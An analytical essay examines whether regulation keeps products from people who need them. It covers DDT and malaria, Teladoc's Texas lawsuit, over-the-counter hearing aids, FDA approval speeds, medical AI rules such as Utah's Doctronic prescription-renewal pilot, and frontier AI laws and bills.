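The best-known access argument outside medicine concerns DDT, a cheap insecticide that kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson warned that widespread spraying was poisoning wildlife. Her critics say that environmentalists then got DDT banned, and that millions of people in poor countries, mostly children, died of malaria as a result.

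There has never been a worldwide ban on using DDT against malaria. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency ended nearly all domestic uses of DDT, which were mainly on crops, but kept an exception for public health and let manufacturers continue exporting it. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty signed in 2001, bars the use of DDT in farming but allows it for controlling insects that carry disease.

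Malaria had also begun to return before the American ban. WHO gave up its campaign for worldwide eradication in 1969, as money ran short and mosquitoes became resistant. Sri Lanka cut its cases from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then stopped spraying because malaria seemed to be nearly gone. By 1969 it had about half a million cases. Banning DDT on crops may have helped control malaria, because farm spraying breeds resistant mosquitoes.

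The dispute about who promoted the story began in earnest in 2008 with an article in the British magazine Prospect by the economist John Quiggin and the blogger Tim Lambert. They traced the story's spread to Steve Milloy and Roger Bate. Milloy led a group that a public relations firm had set up and the tobacco company Philip Morris had secretly funded. Bate founded the campaign group Africa Fighting Malaria with Richard Tren. DDT has no patent, so selling it brings little profit. Quiggin (2007) suggested that the motive was instead to distract WHO, which was leading the fight against smoking, by blaming it for malaria deaths.

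Tobacco company archives support part of this. TobaccoTactics' *Roger Bate* describes a September 1998 letter in which Bate offered Philip Morris his services. But according to DeSmog's *Africa Fighting Malaria (AFM)*, the group sought tobacco money while it was still being planned and did not get it. The documents are good evidence that Bate pitched the idea to the industry, but not that the industry paid for the campaign. Tobacco lobbyists also did not invent the story. Quiggin and Lambert themselves write that the entomologist J. Gordon Edwards was already attacking Carson when Milloy took him up.

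Bate answered in Prospect that he had never been a tobacco lobbyist. He said he had advised Philip Morris on international health for about a month in 1998, and that two charitable foundations had provided most of his earlier organisation's funding. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he called the accusation "a half-baked conspiracy theory" and said DDT was probably the most useful insecticide ever used. Quiggin (2008) replied that Bate had conceded the main point, that the ban on using DDT against malaria was a myth.

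Bate's side still had a case. Aid agencies were reluctant to pay for DDT for many years, which may have the same effect as a ban in a poor country that depends on donors. During the treaty negotiations, some environmental groups wanted to phase out every use. The best evidence of the harm comes from South Africa, which stopped spraying houses with DDT in 1996. Mosquitoes resistant to the replacement insecticide spread, and malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government then brought back DDT and introduced a better drug, and cases fell by about three-quarters in two years.

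South Africa's deaths numbered in the hundreds, however, and no comparable evidence supports the claim of millions. Most African countries had never sprayed DDT on a large scale. Malaria deaths there rose in the 1980s and 1990s largely because the parasite became resistant to chloroquine, the standard drug, and governments had little money for malaria control. Pressure against DDT probably caused deaths in some places, but far fewer than DDT's defenders have claimed.

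### Texas doctors against Teladoc

The alliance Yandle originally described, in which moral and commercial interests support the same rule, also occurs in medicine. Teladoc, a telehealth company, let patients phone a doctor at any hour. Employers paid a subscription, and a consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 at a doctor's office and $1,957 in an emergency room. Teladoc's doctors did not prescribe controlled drugs.

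In 2011 the Texas Medical Board told Teladoc that a doctor had to see a patient face to face before prescribing. A state court ruled that the Board had changed its rule without following proper procedure. The Board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, another state court blocked it, and the Board adopted a permanent rule in April. Most of the Board's 19 members were doctors, so people who might lose patients to Teladoc were deciding whether it could operate.

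Teladoc sued under antitrust law, which bars competitors from acting together to restrict trade. In *Teladoc, Inc., et al. v. Texas Medical Board, et al.* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the rule five days before it would have taken effect. The judge considered the Board's safety evidence to be mostly anecdotes, such as one about a sinus infection that a Teladoc doctor had treated as an ear problem. The Board also said a California study had found that phone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis, but Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote the study, testified that this was a hypothesis from its introduction. His data showed that 6% of Teladoc calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13% of office visits and 20% of emergency visits.

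People probably phone about milder problems, so those percentages don't prove that Teladoc's care was as good, but they are evidence against the Board's claim that phone calls led to more follow-up visits. The evidence on who benefited was mixed. About half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor, but according to the Board, those in the California study lived in richer areas than other patients. Teladoc also had a lot at stake, since 23% of its 2014 revenue came from Texas and its bankers said its share offering would not go ahead under the new rule.

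The judge was deciding only whether to suspend the rule, and the case never went to trial. In 2016 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported Teladoc on appeal and, according to The Texas Tribune (2016), objected that no disinterested state official had reviewed the Board's rules. The Supreme Court had required such supervision the year before, in a case about a North Carolina dental board that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

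The legislature ended the dispute in May 2017 with a law that lets doctors treat new patients remotely. The Texas Medical Association (2017) helped negotiate the law and welcomed it. Teladoc dropped its suit in November, as Semko (2017) reports in *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road*.

### Hearing aids without a prescription

Until 2022, Americans could buy hearing aids only through licensed professionals. Five manufacturers still control about 84% of the US market. In 2017 Congress ordered the FDA to let adults with mild or moderate hearing loss buy hearing aids over the counter, without an examination. The FDA took five years to write the final rules, which Perrone (2022) described as long-awaited in *FDA approves over-the-counter hearing aids in the U.S.*

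Manufacturers and hearing specialists had warned that buyers might miss an underlying disease or damage their hearing. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley, who had sponsored the law, suspected the largest manufacturers of trying to weaken the rule to protect their sales. But the danger to hearing was real. The FDA capped the devices' output at 111 decibels, or 117 for those that automatically turn down loud sounds. GAO's *Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2024) notes that 105 to 110 decibels can damage hearing in less than five minutes. *Extremely High Fitting Range and Dangerous Levels*, a paper on the FDA's limits, argues that they are still too high.

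*Are Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids Affordable, Accessible, and Satisfactory?* (2025) reports what happened next, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 American adults who have trouble hearing.

| | Over the counter | Prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Median price of one hearing aid | $150 | $1,560 |
| Adults with hearing trouble who own one | 6% | 39% |
| Owners who are satisfied | 76% | 83% |
| Owners whose hearing a professional had assessed | 72% | 97% |

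The old rule had kept people who wanted a cheap hearing aid from buying one. They can now get one for a tenth of the price of a prescription aid and are nearly as happy with it. But about a third of the owners of over-the-counter aids also have prescription ones, so the new devices added only about four percentage points to the share of people with any hearing device. Earbuds with features that help people hear added eight. Some of that gain is also due to the over-the-counter rule, because the FDA authorised Apple's version in 2024 as over-the-counter hearing aid software.

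Almost half of the people with hearing trouble still use nothing to help them hear. Some don't think their hearing is bad enough, and others are embarrassed or want a professional's help. Traditional Medicare does not pay for hearing aids. *Within Earshot*, a report by Garden-Monheit, Ramamurti and Freer for an anti-monopoly group, concludes that deregulation was "necessary, but insufficient" and calls for Medicare to cover hearing aids.

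The established companies have lost little so far. Prescription sales held steady, and an average pair still costs more than $2,600, according to The Capitol Forum's *Four Years After OTC Hearing Aid Rule* (2026). All five manufacturers own clinics, and four own companies that manage hearing benefits for insurers. Four of the five launched their own over-the-counter brands around the time the rule took effect. GN, one of those four, dropped a model in 2024, and Sony left the over-the-counter market in April 2026. The manufacturers say that patients have more choice than ever and that many want professional advice. Only one in five owners of over-the-counter aids in the survey had managed without such advice, which supports the second claim.

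### Large companies get faster reviews

Strict rules can also help large companies without anyone lobbying for them. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months of review, the agency had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies and 15% of those from small ones. Earlier researchers had left out drugs that the FDA never approved, which made the advantage of large companies look less than half as big.

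Carpenter and colleagues found little support for many economists' assumption that large companies buy this advantage with political influence. Foreign companies, which can't donate to American campaigns, got decisions about two months faster than American ones. Older companies did worse than younger ones. Spending on lobbying had no consistent effect once the researchers controlled for how many drugs a company had submitted before.

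By one estimate, familiarity accounts for 30 to 55% of large companies' advantage in FDA review times. FDA reviewers can't watch a company run its trials, but over the years they learn whether to trust its data. Reviews were about three months shorter for roughly every six earlier submissions a company had made. The estimate for "disease politics" is another 15 to 20%. Patients press hardest for the first drugs for a disease, and large companies seem better at developing drugs for diseases with well-organised patients.

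The study is limited because it applies lobbying figures from the late 1990s to the whole period. Companies may also do better with practice because they learn what the FDA wants. The economist Mary Olson found that the advantage had disappeared in later years, though Carpenter and colleagues found it about equally large before and after the 1992 law on review fees. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a small company that complains about delay may have a better case than a large one, and a large company may be content with slow reviews that hold back its smaller rivals more.

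### Signs a reader can check

Most people who hear an access argument can't judge a drug trial, but they can find out a few things about the person making it, including who pays them. US charities don't have to publish their donors' names, and many groups leave sponsors off their websites, so companies' own lists of grants are often more useful. It is a better sign if the sponsor is disclosed.

Another sign of whether a speaker wants poor people to have a product is what they say about price, since money is usually the next obstacle. ACT UP demanded lower prices as well as faster access, and Garden-Monheit and colleagues want both cheap hearing aids and insurance to pay for them. The Goldwater Institute's right-to-try law, by contrast, left patients with the whole bill. This sign is weaker for people who oppose subsidies on principle, but they can still support other ways of cutting prices.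 Africa Fighting Malaria, for instance, published research against import taxes on medicines in poor countries.

The speaker's attitude to evidence is probably the best sign of whose interests an access argument serves. Activists who asked for the parallel track wanted the trials to continue, and the Treatment Action Group (TAG) wanted larger ones. A company that believes in its product loses little by agreeing to complete a trial by a deadline and to withdraw the product if it fails. A company that wants early sales without those conditions is asking patients to risk their health while refusing to risk its sales.

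It also helps to know whether the people named in the argument have asked for the change. The South African government's decision to bring back DDT is better evidence of need than anything a Washington think tank wrote. Some African health ministers, however, did not want RotaShield without local trials. A lack of requests is weaker evidence, because uninsured patients and people in remote villages rarely have anyone to speak for them at a hearing.

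These signs help a reader decide how closely to check an argument, but they can't show that it is wrong. A seller is often the first to know that a product works and the only one with the money to fight a bad rule. Cipla stood to profit if the US government bought generic HIV pills, but the pills were good. Teladoc was protecting a share offering when it sued the Texas Medical Board, but the Board's evidence was poor. Sincere people can be wrong too, as the cancer patients who sued for access to laetrile were.

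## Do rules on medical AI keep care from people who lack it?

A lack of money and of tested tools keeps medical AI from poor patients more often than the law does. Anyone with a phone can already ask a chatbot for medical advice. Some makers of medical AI see themselves in Cipla's or Teladoc's position, with a useful product that a rule keeps from willing patients, and they are right about a few jobs. American law generally reserves prescribing for licensed people, and some states now reserve therapy for them too, so an AI program can't legally do either job alone, even for someone who has no doctor or therapist.

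### The argument and its critics

Justin Leventhal of the American Consumer Institute, a non-profit research group, argues in RealClearHealth's *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill* that laws requiring a doctor to check every AI result prolong the shortage of specialists. Leventhal writes that rural areas are "precisely the settings where validated autonomous AI could expand access". Leventhal would still require AI tools to match human performance on measured results and have regulators monitor them afterwards.

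Sellers also make this argument. Marc Fischer runs Dogtown Media, which builds health apps, including some for mothers and newborns in underserved communities. In September 2025 he wrote in the Times of San Diego about a California bill meant to reduce bias in health AI. An amendment would have required an outside audit before a company launched or updated a tool. Fischer argued that such regulation limits care "especially in the very communities it claims to help", and he joined an industry campaign that got the amendment withdrawn. Auditing every update could well be too much for a small company, but Fischer named no product that the audits would have stopped.

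In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026) expects money to matter more than rules. Amirfar helps run a Brooklyn hospital that treats many poor patients, who are often the last to benefit from new technology. Small hospitals were more than 34 percentage points behind large ones in adopting full electronic health records. Yearly growth in hospitals' adoption of electronic records rose from 3.2% to 14.2% after Congress provided $27 billion. Insurers can afford AI, and 71% of those in a 2025 survey used it in deciding which care to pay for. Poor hospitals may not be able to buy tools good enough to contest insurers' refusals.

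Poor patients may also get AI early, in place of a doctor. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 on Akido Labs, whose clinics in southern California use an AI program to guide a medical assistant's questions and suggest a diagnosis, which a doctor approves later. The doctor doesn't have to speak to patients on Medicaid, though many other insurers require it. The lawyer Leah Goodridge and the doctor Oni Blackstock objected in the Guardian that companies should not use people in poverty as a testing ground. Their worry is compatible with Amirfar's, because rich hospitals are likely to be the first to get AI that helps a doctor, while poor clinics are likely to be the first to get AI that does part of the doctor's job.

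### What the rules forbid

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show they are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale, often without a new trial in patients. By August 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* (Pearl, 2026). Most of them analyse medical images.

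Some software needs no authorisation. Since 2016 federal law has exempted programs that advise a doctor, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. In January 2026 the FDA widened this exemption in practice by saying it would not act against a program that gives the doctor a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. It also loosened its policy on wearable devices that estimate values such as blood pressure, if they are sold for general wellness rather than for managing a disease.

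The exemption for advice to doctors does not cover programs that advise patients directly, so a company selling a diagnostic program to people without a doctor faces a stricter rule than one selling to hospitals. This supports the access argument, although a doctor can catch some of a program's mistakes and a patient usually can't. General-purpose chatbots mostly avoid the stricter rule because their makers don't sell them as medical devices.

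Leventhal also complains that the FDA takes too long to review updates. Since 2022, the law has let a company get planned updates approved in advance, along with the tests it will run on them. Leventhal wants this to become the normal process.

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July (Tanner 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, which promotes common standards, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules might decide smaller states are "not worth it". Some small states are also rural and short of doctors, so they could lose more than others. But not every state law limits access; California forbids insurers to let AI alone decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary.

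Illinois has one of the strictest limits on AI therapy. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and companies that offer AI therapy to the public risk fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they are not human. Some laws protect only a job title. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes one in Oregon that bans a "nonhuman entity" from calling itself a nurse.

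### Does AI help people who get little care?

Pearl, a former head of a large doctors' group, wants the government to put chatbots in libraries, community centres and public clinics and teach people to use them. Pearl cites a study in which general chatbots did at least as well as AI tools made for doctors. That result reflects the programs' medical knowledge, but patients also have to describe their symptoms and understand the answers.

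Andrew Bean of Oxford and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of illnesses and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. When the chatbots were given the full description, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way. Participants often left out important details when they consulted the chatbots. The chatbots dated from 2024, and today's are much stronger and may ask better questions, so the gap has probably narrowed.

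AI has done better when a health worker uses it. Robert Korom of Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of 39,849 visits. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues who got no warnings. About 4% of patients in both groups later said they did not feel better, so the study did not show that the warnings improved patients' health.

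The clearest gain in access came from a device the FDA had authorised. In 2024, Risa Wolf of Johns Hopkins and colleagues reported on 164 young people with diabetes, who need regular eye examinations to prevent blindness. Half were referred to an eye specialist, and the other half were offered an AI examination at their diabetes clinic. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The AI replaced a specialist, as Leventhal recommends, and FDA authorisation did not prevent this.

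The best evidence on therapy is a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to the chatbot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depressed users' symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average, far more than on the waiting list. A waiting list is a suitable comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. But staff read the messages and had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot. A company selling such a program to thousands of people would need similar monitoring.

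### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions. Patients whose prescription has run out need a licensed prescriber to renew it, even if their illness has not changed. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). In January 2026 the office waived state rules for 12 months so that the company Doctronic could test its AI program. Federal law does not technically allow this either, but the FDA signalled it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

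The program checks the patient's identity and prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, and it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. Some of the evidence for it came from a company study of urgent-care cases, in which the AI agreed with the clinician's diagnosis in four out of five cases and with the treatment plan in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Urgent-care results are a poor guide to how well the program renews long-term prescriptions, such as a heart drug that someone has taken for years.

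The state planned three phases. In phase 1, a doctor would approve every renewal before the pharmacy got it. This phase was to cover the first 250 patients, according to Healthesystems. In phase 2, a doctor would review renewals soon after the program issued them, and in phase 3, doctors would check random samples.

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that without that chance a patient may stay on the wrong drug for years. Officials refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still checking everything (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

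All 11 members who signed the letter were doctors or physician assistants, so they had a professional interest, as did the Texas board that tried to stop Teladoc. But this board could only advise, and part of its concern was justified. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to several drugs on Doctronic's list, including flecainide, one of the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths in the trial Kessler described. The outside experts who reviewed the list before the launch had allowed flecainide, but in May the AI office proposed removing it. The office also wanted patients on blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and to see a doctor after about 90 days.

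The office also asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service denying liability for malpractice, and to exempt prescription renewals from a damages cap that could be as low as $200. Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about who is responsible for a harmful error, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results the state published for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 65 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed those doubtful cases and shared the doubts in only about two. Doctors considered about nine of the 28 referrals unnecessary.

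These figures are encouraging but biased in the program's favor. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had objected, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged the renewals on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. The American College of Physicians warned that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the program is safe to use alone. The state has since started an independent review.

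Nobody has yet measured whether patients benefit. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit were due in later phases. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle says that failing to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription. But his figures include patients who can't afford the drug, and a renewal doesn't help them.

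Patients without a doctor also had other options. A Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval, usually for 30 days. That can cover a month's wait for an appointment, but it doesn't help patients who never get one.

The office's memorandum also considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical records. The office admits that records matter most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot treats. It rejected a strict requirement, partly because that would shut out people with no previous doctor. But the strict version would have let patients without records have a free video or phone appointment with a Doctronic clinician instead, so only people who refused both would have lost access. A free appointment is also what someone without a doctor most needs. The office chose to recommend records or an appointment and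 to ask patients who decline for their reasons.

In November the pilot was still in phase 1. Unless the state extends it, the 12-month pilot will end in January 2027 without the AI having renewed a prescription on its own. Utah has meanwhile added pilots for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators (Stevens 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

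### Liability for biased tools

A rule can also reduce access without banning anything. AI tools are often less accurate for groups with less medical data, and a federal anti-discrimination rule requires doctors and hospitals to try to find and reduce such bias. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when doctors bear the cost of a biased tool's mistakes.

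In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments and consults the AI only when unsure. The doctor uses an AI with accuracy *ρ* in a share 2*ρ* − 1 − 2*k* of cases, where *k* is the cost of using it minus the doctor's gain from being paid to use it, as a fraction of the benefit of the right treatment. If the AI is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, the doctor also risks liability *L*, measured on the same scale, for following a wrong recommendation for one of them. This reduces the share for those patients by a further 2(1 − *ρ*)*L*.

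The company decides how accurate to make the tool for each group. The figures below are invented but follow the model's equations. They assume that the two groups are the same size, that *k* is 0.05, and that improving the tool's accuracy for disadvantaged patients costs twice as much as improving it for the other group.

| Liability *L* | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | AI use, advantaged | AI use, disadvantaged |
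|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 72% | 70% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 77% | 43% | 43% |

Low liability leads the company to improve the tool slightly for disadvantaged patients, but not enough to reassure doctors, who then use AI less for those patients than before. When liability is higher, the company earns more by making the tool equally accurate for everyone. Doctors then face no extra risk in using it for disadvantaged patients, so they use it more for these patients.

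A company required to make its tool equally accurate for advantaged and disadvantaged patients does so mostly by making it less accurate for the advantaged. Luan and colleagues show that the requirement can even leave both groups worse off, because doctors whom insurers pay for each use also use the tool for disadvantaged patients who gain too little from it to justify the cost.

The model contains no data, so it can't show whether American doctors have cut back on AI. It also assumes that doctors know how accurate a tool is for each group, though few can know this. Its most useful lesson for regulators is that mild liability for doctors may be worse for poor patients than either no liability or heavy liability. Putting liability on the maker, as Utah wants to do with Doctronic, would give doctors less reason to avoid the tool, though the maker might raise its price or withdraw it.

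### Would European rules help poorer countries?

Contrary to the access argument, Gross and Geiger (2026) argue in *No Digital Omnibus!* that strict European rules could help poorer countries get safe AI. More than half the world's people lack essential health services, and health workers in Uganda, Ecuador and Yemen have started to use AI to make up for it. Governments that can't check the products themselves could copy Europe's rules, including the EU's 2024 AI Act. They therefore oppose the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission proposal to loosen some of those rules, which they say would remove transparency safeguards for high-risk health AI.

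Copying a law resembles African drug regulators' reliance on European or WHO reviews, but it is less useful because those reviewers check the actual product. Under a copied law, someone must still inspect each program, and a company may sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere. As with rifapentine, a European review may also provide little evidence about African patients, whose languages a program may handle badly. A shared review of particular products, tested where people will use them, would help more.

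Gross and Geiger cite no measured harm from unregulated medical AI in a poorer country, and no case in which European AI rules prevented such harm. They acknowledge that many health uses of generative AI may fall outside the Act's strictest category. The Nairobi study suggests that poorer countries can produce their own evidence, at least when a local clinic network and an AI company work together.

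### Where the argument holds

The access argument is strongest for a tool that does one job, has passed a trial and would serve people who otherwise get nothing. The diabetic eye examination meets these conditions, but the FDA has already allowed it, and clinics that don't offer it mostly lack money or staff. Therapy chatbots may meet them soon. Illinois would then be barring a treatment that works, because its law makes no exception for programs with good trial results, and residents who can't find a therapist may turn to ordinary chatbots that nobody has tested as treatment. A milder law would exempt programs that pass a trial and have staff watching for emergencies.

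The law is a real obstacle to prescription renewals, but nobody knows how many people would take their medicines if an AI could renew them. Doctronic charged only $4 a renewal at launch, so price is less of a problem than it was with right-to-try drugs. The state has not yet reported how many users lack a doctor or are poor, and it should find out before it moves to phase 2. A mistake harms the patient who asked for the renewal, sometimes irreversibly, as with bleeding in the brain, but a patient can't consent to a risk that shows up only in a blood test nobody ordered.

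Utah's method is the milder rule that the fifth condition requires. The state lifted a rule for one company and kept doctors checking while it gathered evidence, much as the parallel track supplied ddI while the trials continued. Utah would learn more by comparing Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew prescriptions in the usual way, and counting missed doses and hospital stays in both groups.

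## Do frontier AI rules keep AI from people who need it?

Current laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have barely limited anyone's access to AI. Neither the EU nor any American state requires a company to get approval before releasing such a model. The people who use AI least mostly live in countries without such laws, and they lack an internet connection, money or a model that works well in their language. Future laws could restrict access more, because several bills in Congress would let the federal government block a model, and one would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced one.

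### Cures, small companies and poor countries

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many AI companies, wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and hardly anyone was.

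By the autumn of 2026 some heads of AI companies were urging a slowdown. Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' medical records, replied in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (2026) that misdiagnosis already kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. Newton gave two examples of how AI can help. In five hospitals that used an AI warning system for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, patients were 18.7% less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers.

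The Swedish result is strong evidence because the researchers assigned women at random. The alert result is weaker evidence, because the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly may have differed from the rest. Newton recognises that neither program is a frontier model, and asks critics who are worried only about frontier models to exempt medicine. The American laws described below already exclude such programs, because they cover only models trained with enormous computing power.

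The argument is stronger when it concerns general models that help scientists find treatments. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Suppose the resulting treatments eventually prevented one in ten of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. By Gieringer's method, a rule that delayed AI by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths, and a one-week delay would lead to about 115,000.

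If those assumptions are right, even a short delay is therefore very harmful. The weakest assumption is that nothing can begin until the model is released. A company can use a model for its own research before selling it, and a new drug still has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

Andreessen's firm also speaks for small companies, which it calls "Little Tech". In December 2025 it asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how companies build models, arguing that startups can't afford the lawyers that large companies can. President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed the same month, described fifty different sets of rules as especially hard on startups.

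Governments make the access argument on behalf of poorer countries. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, encouraged other countries to adopt AI and rejected global governance of it. The American government was also promoting its companies' exports at the summit. Still, poorer countries have reason to worry about rules made elsewhere. An American decision deprived them of the RotaShield vaccine, and they depend on a few American and Chinese companies for frontier models.

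### What the rules require

California nearly adopted a much stricter law than the one it has. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required an outside auditor and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

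The replacement, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls it very light-touch and reports that, to satisfy opponents, legislators dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
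|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, and report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours, file statements with a state office and help pay for it | $1 million, then $3 million |
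| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | All makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; the largest must also test for serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
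| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Six large companies | Set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | None, because it is voluntary |

A developer that passes California's computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, which a company would normally publish anyway. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to a projection cited by JD Supra, about 30 models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so these lighter duties will reach more companies.

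New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The legislature cut its maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But New York's new oversight office can write further rules, and large developers will fund it through fees that California does not charge (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

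Illinois is stricter because it requires a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does. The Illinois audit and safety framework duties start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of the five sets of rules requires approval before release. The European Commission comes closest to a veto, since it can order a company to withdraw a model already on the market. Its fines are also the only ones large enough to worry a very large company. A company with $100 billion in revenue risks a $3 billion fine in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

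The voluntary arrangements in Washington may matter more than the laws. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) describes the arrangement as effectively giving the government influence over the models. The September accord added commitments on company safety teams and auditors, and Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January 2027. A company that wants the government's goodwill may delay a release until CAISI finishes testing, even though no law requires it to.

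### Bills that would let the government block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release because it would require premarket approval for advanced AI models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would start almost immediately,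 but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

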